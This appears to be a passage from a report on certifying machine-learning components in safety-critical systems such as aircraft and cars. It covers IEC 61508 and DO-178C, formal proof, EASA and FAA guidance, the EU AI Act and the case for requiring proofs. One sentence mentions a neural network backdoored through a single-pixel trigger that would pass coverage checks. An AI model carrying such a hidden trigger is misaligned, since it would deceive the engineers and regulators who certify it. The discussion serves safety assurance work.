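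The rules usually leave the regulator some freedom. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on a panel of aviation engineers and executives, one of whom called the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator" a skeleton key in American aviation rules, because it lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve a new technology if its maker can show that it is safe.

### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

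IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and the standards for cars, railways and industrial machinery build on it. It defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. The table shows how often a function may fail at each level and the 2010 edition's advice on methods for writing the software's safety requirements.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use | Semi-formal methods | Formal methods |
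|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | recommended | no recommendation |
| 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | recommended | recommended |
| 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | highly recommended | recommended |
| 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | highly recommended | highly recommended |

The first set of figures applies to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly figures apply to functions that work all the time, such as steering. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues calculate in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that one failure in 10^9 hours is one in about 114,000 years.

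A team can leave out a "highly recommended" method, but it has to justify the decision to its assessor. For this task, the standard also treats semi-formal and formal methods as alternatives, so a team can reach level 4 without writing its requirements in mathematics.

Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that engineers apply the failure rates only to random hardware failures. The standards treat every software fault as systematic, and engineers address these faults by choosing techniques for the required level from tables. A level 4 certificate for software therefore confirms that its developers built it with great care, but not that anyone measured its failure rate.

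### Proof in place of tests for aircraft software

The software in airliners follows a different standard, DO-178C. Its levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure could be catastrophic. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. Since late 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has allowed engineers to replace some of the tests with formal analysis.

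Engineers who rely on tests have to show that they tested every requirement and that the tests ran all of the code. A proof doesn't run the code, so for proofs DO-333 replaces the second condition with four checks.

- Every requirement has a proof, and the engineers have justified every assumption behind it, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements specify an output for every possible input. If one rule covers gaps below 50 metres and another covers gaps above 50, a gap of exactly 50 has no rule.
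- Each output depends only on the inputs that the designers intended.
- A manual review has found no code that serves no requirement.

Airbus has used proofs in this way for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes down mathematically what each small piece of code must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than testing each piece, mainly because it makes later changes easier to check. Airbus still tests how the pieces work together, since it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language.

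Dassault tried formal analysis on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. The software had to meet a few hundred conditions even with abnormal inputs. A tool that calculates ranges of values proved about 85 per cent of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. This supplemented a manual analysis that engineers had used because testing these conditions would have been costly and inconclusive. Even the most thorough use of formal methods does not remove the need for some testing, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the draft of DO-333.

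### Why learned components fit badly

Both standards assume that people designed the software piece by piece. Airbus can prove that a piece of code does what its designer intended, but no designer gave an individual weight in a neural network a particular purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measuring how much of the code the tests run is almost useless here, because a single test can run 100 per cent of it. A network with the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues triggered with one pixel would easily pass such a check.

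Networks that imitate an existing table or algorithm are a partial exception. The table or algorithm gives the correct output for every input, so engineers can specify exactly what the network should do, but they still cannot trace that behaviour to particular weights.

A committee could add tables of AI techniques to IEC 61508, but Adler and Klaes doubt that this would work. The new techniques should be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software at the same level, but the standards contain no measure of effectiveness for comparing them. Many networks are also far from being able to meet the level 4 target. A safety function at that level may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, whereas networks for common classification tasks are wrong between once in ten and once in 1,000 times. A car records the same pedestrian in many successive images, so the network has several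 chances to be right, but whatever causes an error in one image often causes another in the next.

### Standards written for AI

Several committees have been trying to fill this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for the first class. They are not adequate for the second, but engineers can identify other methods that would give the system the properties it needs. Nobody knows of adequate methods for the third.

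TR 5469 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The second arrangement is essentially the Simplex design. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* keeps these conventional safety functions in the scope of the second part, which gives guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of how to apply the series. The comment period for a draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

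For road vehicles, ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends two older standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. It calls for a structured argument that the AI is safe enough for its task. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, bases the assessment on a safety case. It specifies in detail which topics the case must cover, but developers can choose their methods, and there is no minimum level of performance for the vehicle. Under either document, a proof can support part of the argument, alongside tests and hazard analysis.

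IEEE 7009 is the standard closest to this subject because it deals specifically with fail-safe design in autonomous systems. According to the abstract on StandICT.eu, a European site that tracks technology standards, it has been published and explains how to test whether a system fails safely and how to grade the result from weak to strong. This grade differs from an integrity level, which depends on how dangerous a failure would be. A railway signal that drops to "stop" and a driverless car that stops in a motorway lane might be at opposite ends of the scale, even if both had to meet the same integrity level.

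### Aviation's rules for machine learning

In Europe, EASA set out to write general guidance on aviation AI before approving any systems, while the FAA in the United States prefers to learn from individual applications.

EASA's guidance, a concept paper, centers on learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as planned work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a network's training. Under one objective, applicants set a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data, and they typically support this limit with extensive tests and theoretical analysis. EASA is exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as further ways to meet its objectives, but requires neither. If engineers cannot fully explain how a network works, EASA expects additional safety measures.

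EASA said that it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, the top of the scale. At lower levels, it would accept only networks that developers train before installation on examples with known answers. Making a network part of a larger system does not by itself lower the network's level, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a guard instead of providing evidence for the network itself.

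EASA (2026) opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be far away or absent. EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). A second proposal, due in 2026, is to adapt this general framework to each area of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards these requirements for each area.

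An industry standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States is supposed to bring the two approaches together. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the seventh draft covers only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and nothing above level C. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

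The FAA worries that the new standard puts too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for the trained network, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Formal analysis suits the second requirement because a robustness proof measures that change directly, on the network that will be used in flight. Records of careful training show only that a good result is likely.

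### What the EU AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in many regulated products. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep records and allow people to oversee the system. They must also test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and it must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

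None of these duties requires a formal proof or any other specific kind of evidence. The Act does list backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust, and its examples of human oversight include a stop button that halts the system in a safe state. But stopping is not always safe, as driverless cars showed when they blocked junctions in San Francisco, and the Act leaves the provider to work out what a safe state would be.

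Technical standards will supply most of the detail of the EU AI Act's requirements, because a provider that follows the officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. For cars and aircraft, the Act works mainly through those industries' existing laws. EASA presents its 2025 rule proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Standards bodies therefore still have time to decide how much weight to give formal evidence.

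### What authorities have accepted so far

The clearest precedent is a small neural network, developed by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a job previously done by an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is at level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins deliberately chose a modest function because, as one of its engineers told the panel Evans describes, it wanted to test the certification process itself. That process took over a year of work with the FAA.

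Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, list three kinds of evidence that the company submitted:

- the network's design and the conditions in which it should operate;
- the training data and how Collins had collected and used them;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements.

The FAA approved a document that sets out how such evidence can satisfy its rules for this function. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network is only one component of a larger system. The listed evidence does not include a formal proof, and an assessor would have little need for one because the pilot can ignore the network's advice.

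Collins has also produced formal evidence for a learned function. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method for networks that approximate a known function with a few inputs, each within fixed limits. The software divides all possible inputs into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a proof fails, it adds data and divides the region further. For the cruising-altitude network, such a proof might show that the advice is within 500 feet (an invented threshold) of the algorithm's answer for every permitted combination of aircraft weight and air temperature. Clavière reports success with a neural network in an avionics function, but does not report that an authority has approved the network on that basis.

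The ForMuLA project on bearing life involved a regulator more directly, because EASA took part. EASA concluded that formal methods can help with some of its key certification objectives, but this was a research finding, not an approval. None of these projects shows a regulator accepting a formal proof as the main reason to approve a learned function whose failure could kill people.

### Whether regulators should require proof

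For a function that works continuously at level 4, testing alone would take about 34,000 failure-free years on one unit. A regulator that wants evidence of such reliability, not only of careful work, therefore has little choice but to ask for some kind of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues apply similar reasoning to very capable AI. Making proof compulsory would also prevent companies from picking whatever evidence is cheapest to produce. The case for compulsory proof is weaker for functions that act only on demand. For these, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and a simulator can run that many.

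*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification instead. It objects that verification is too hard in the worst case to be practical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and that the usual methods need full access to the network's weights. The first objection is too broad, since α,β-CROWN has handled the far larger VGG-16, though only for small changes to particular images. The second matters when a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier that keeps the weights secret, but a regulator could make access a condition of approval.

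A greater difficulty is deciding what the proof should establish. If a regulator required a proof for a pedestrian detector, nobody could state in full what the detector must do. The developer would have to abandon the detector or prove an easier property, such as local robustness, which would make the certificate look stronger without making pedestrians safer. The regulator could instead require a formally proven guard around the network, but Adler and Klaes point out that this can reduce performance. A robot arm that always moves slowly is easy to show safe, but it does less work than one that slows down only when a person is near. The faster arm, however, needs a reliable way to detect people.

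They therefore want the authority to judge the whole safety case. Developers would choose measures for their particular system and argue that these are sufficient, and the assessor would check that argument instead of checking for techniques listed in a table. Paul, Prince and colleagues explore a similar approach for the FAA, using an AI-assisted system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Their method builds on three "overarching properties": the designers have correctly defined what the system should do, the system does it in foreseeable conditions, and anything else it does is harmless. A proof can help with the second property, but the first depends on hazard analysis and expert judgement.

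Industry tends to favour this freedom. The Collins engineer on the panel argued that companies should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of whether it uses a neural network. The argument is reasonable, since a passenger is equally at risk from either kind of software, though companies have an interest in choosing their own evidence. This freedom requires assessors who can recognise a weak argument, as the Nimrod disaster showed.

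Regulators could base a workable rule for the highest levels on IEC 61508's "highly recommended". When engineers can state a requirement precisely, such as a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, regulators could expect a proof or a good explanation for its absence. For other requirements, they would have to judge the argument as a whole. The rule would change little in European aviation at first, because EASA's guidance keeps learned components out of the two highest levels even if their makers can prove some of their properties.
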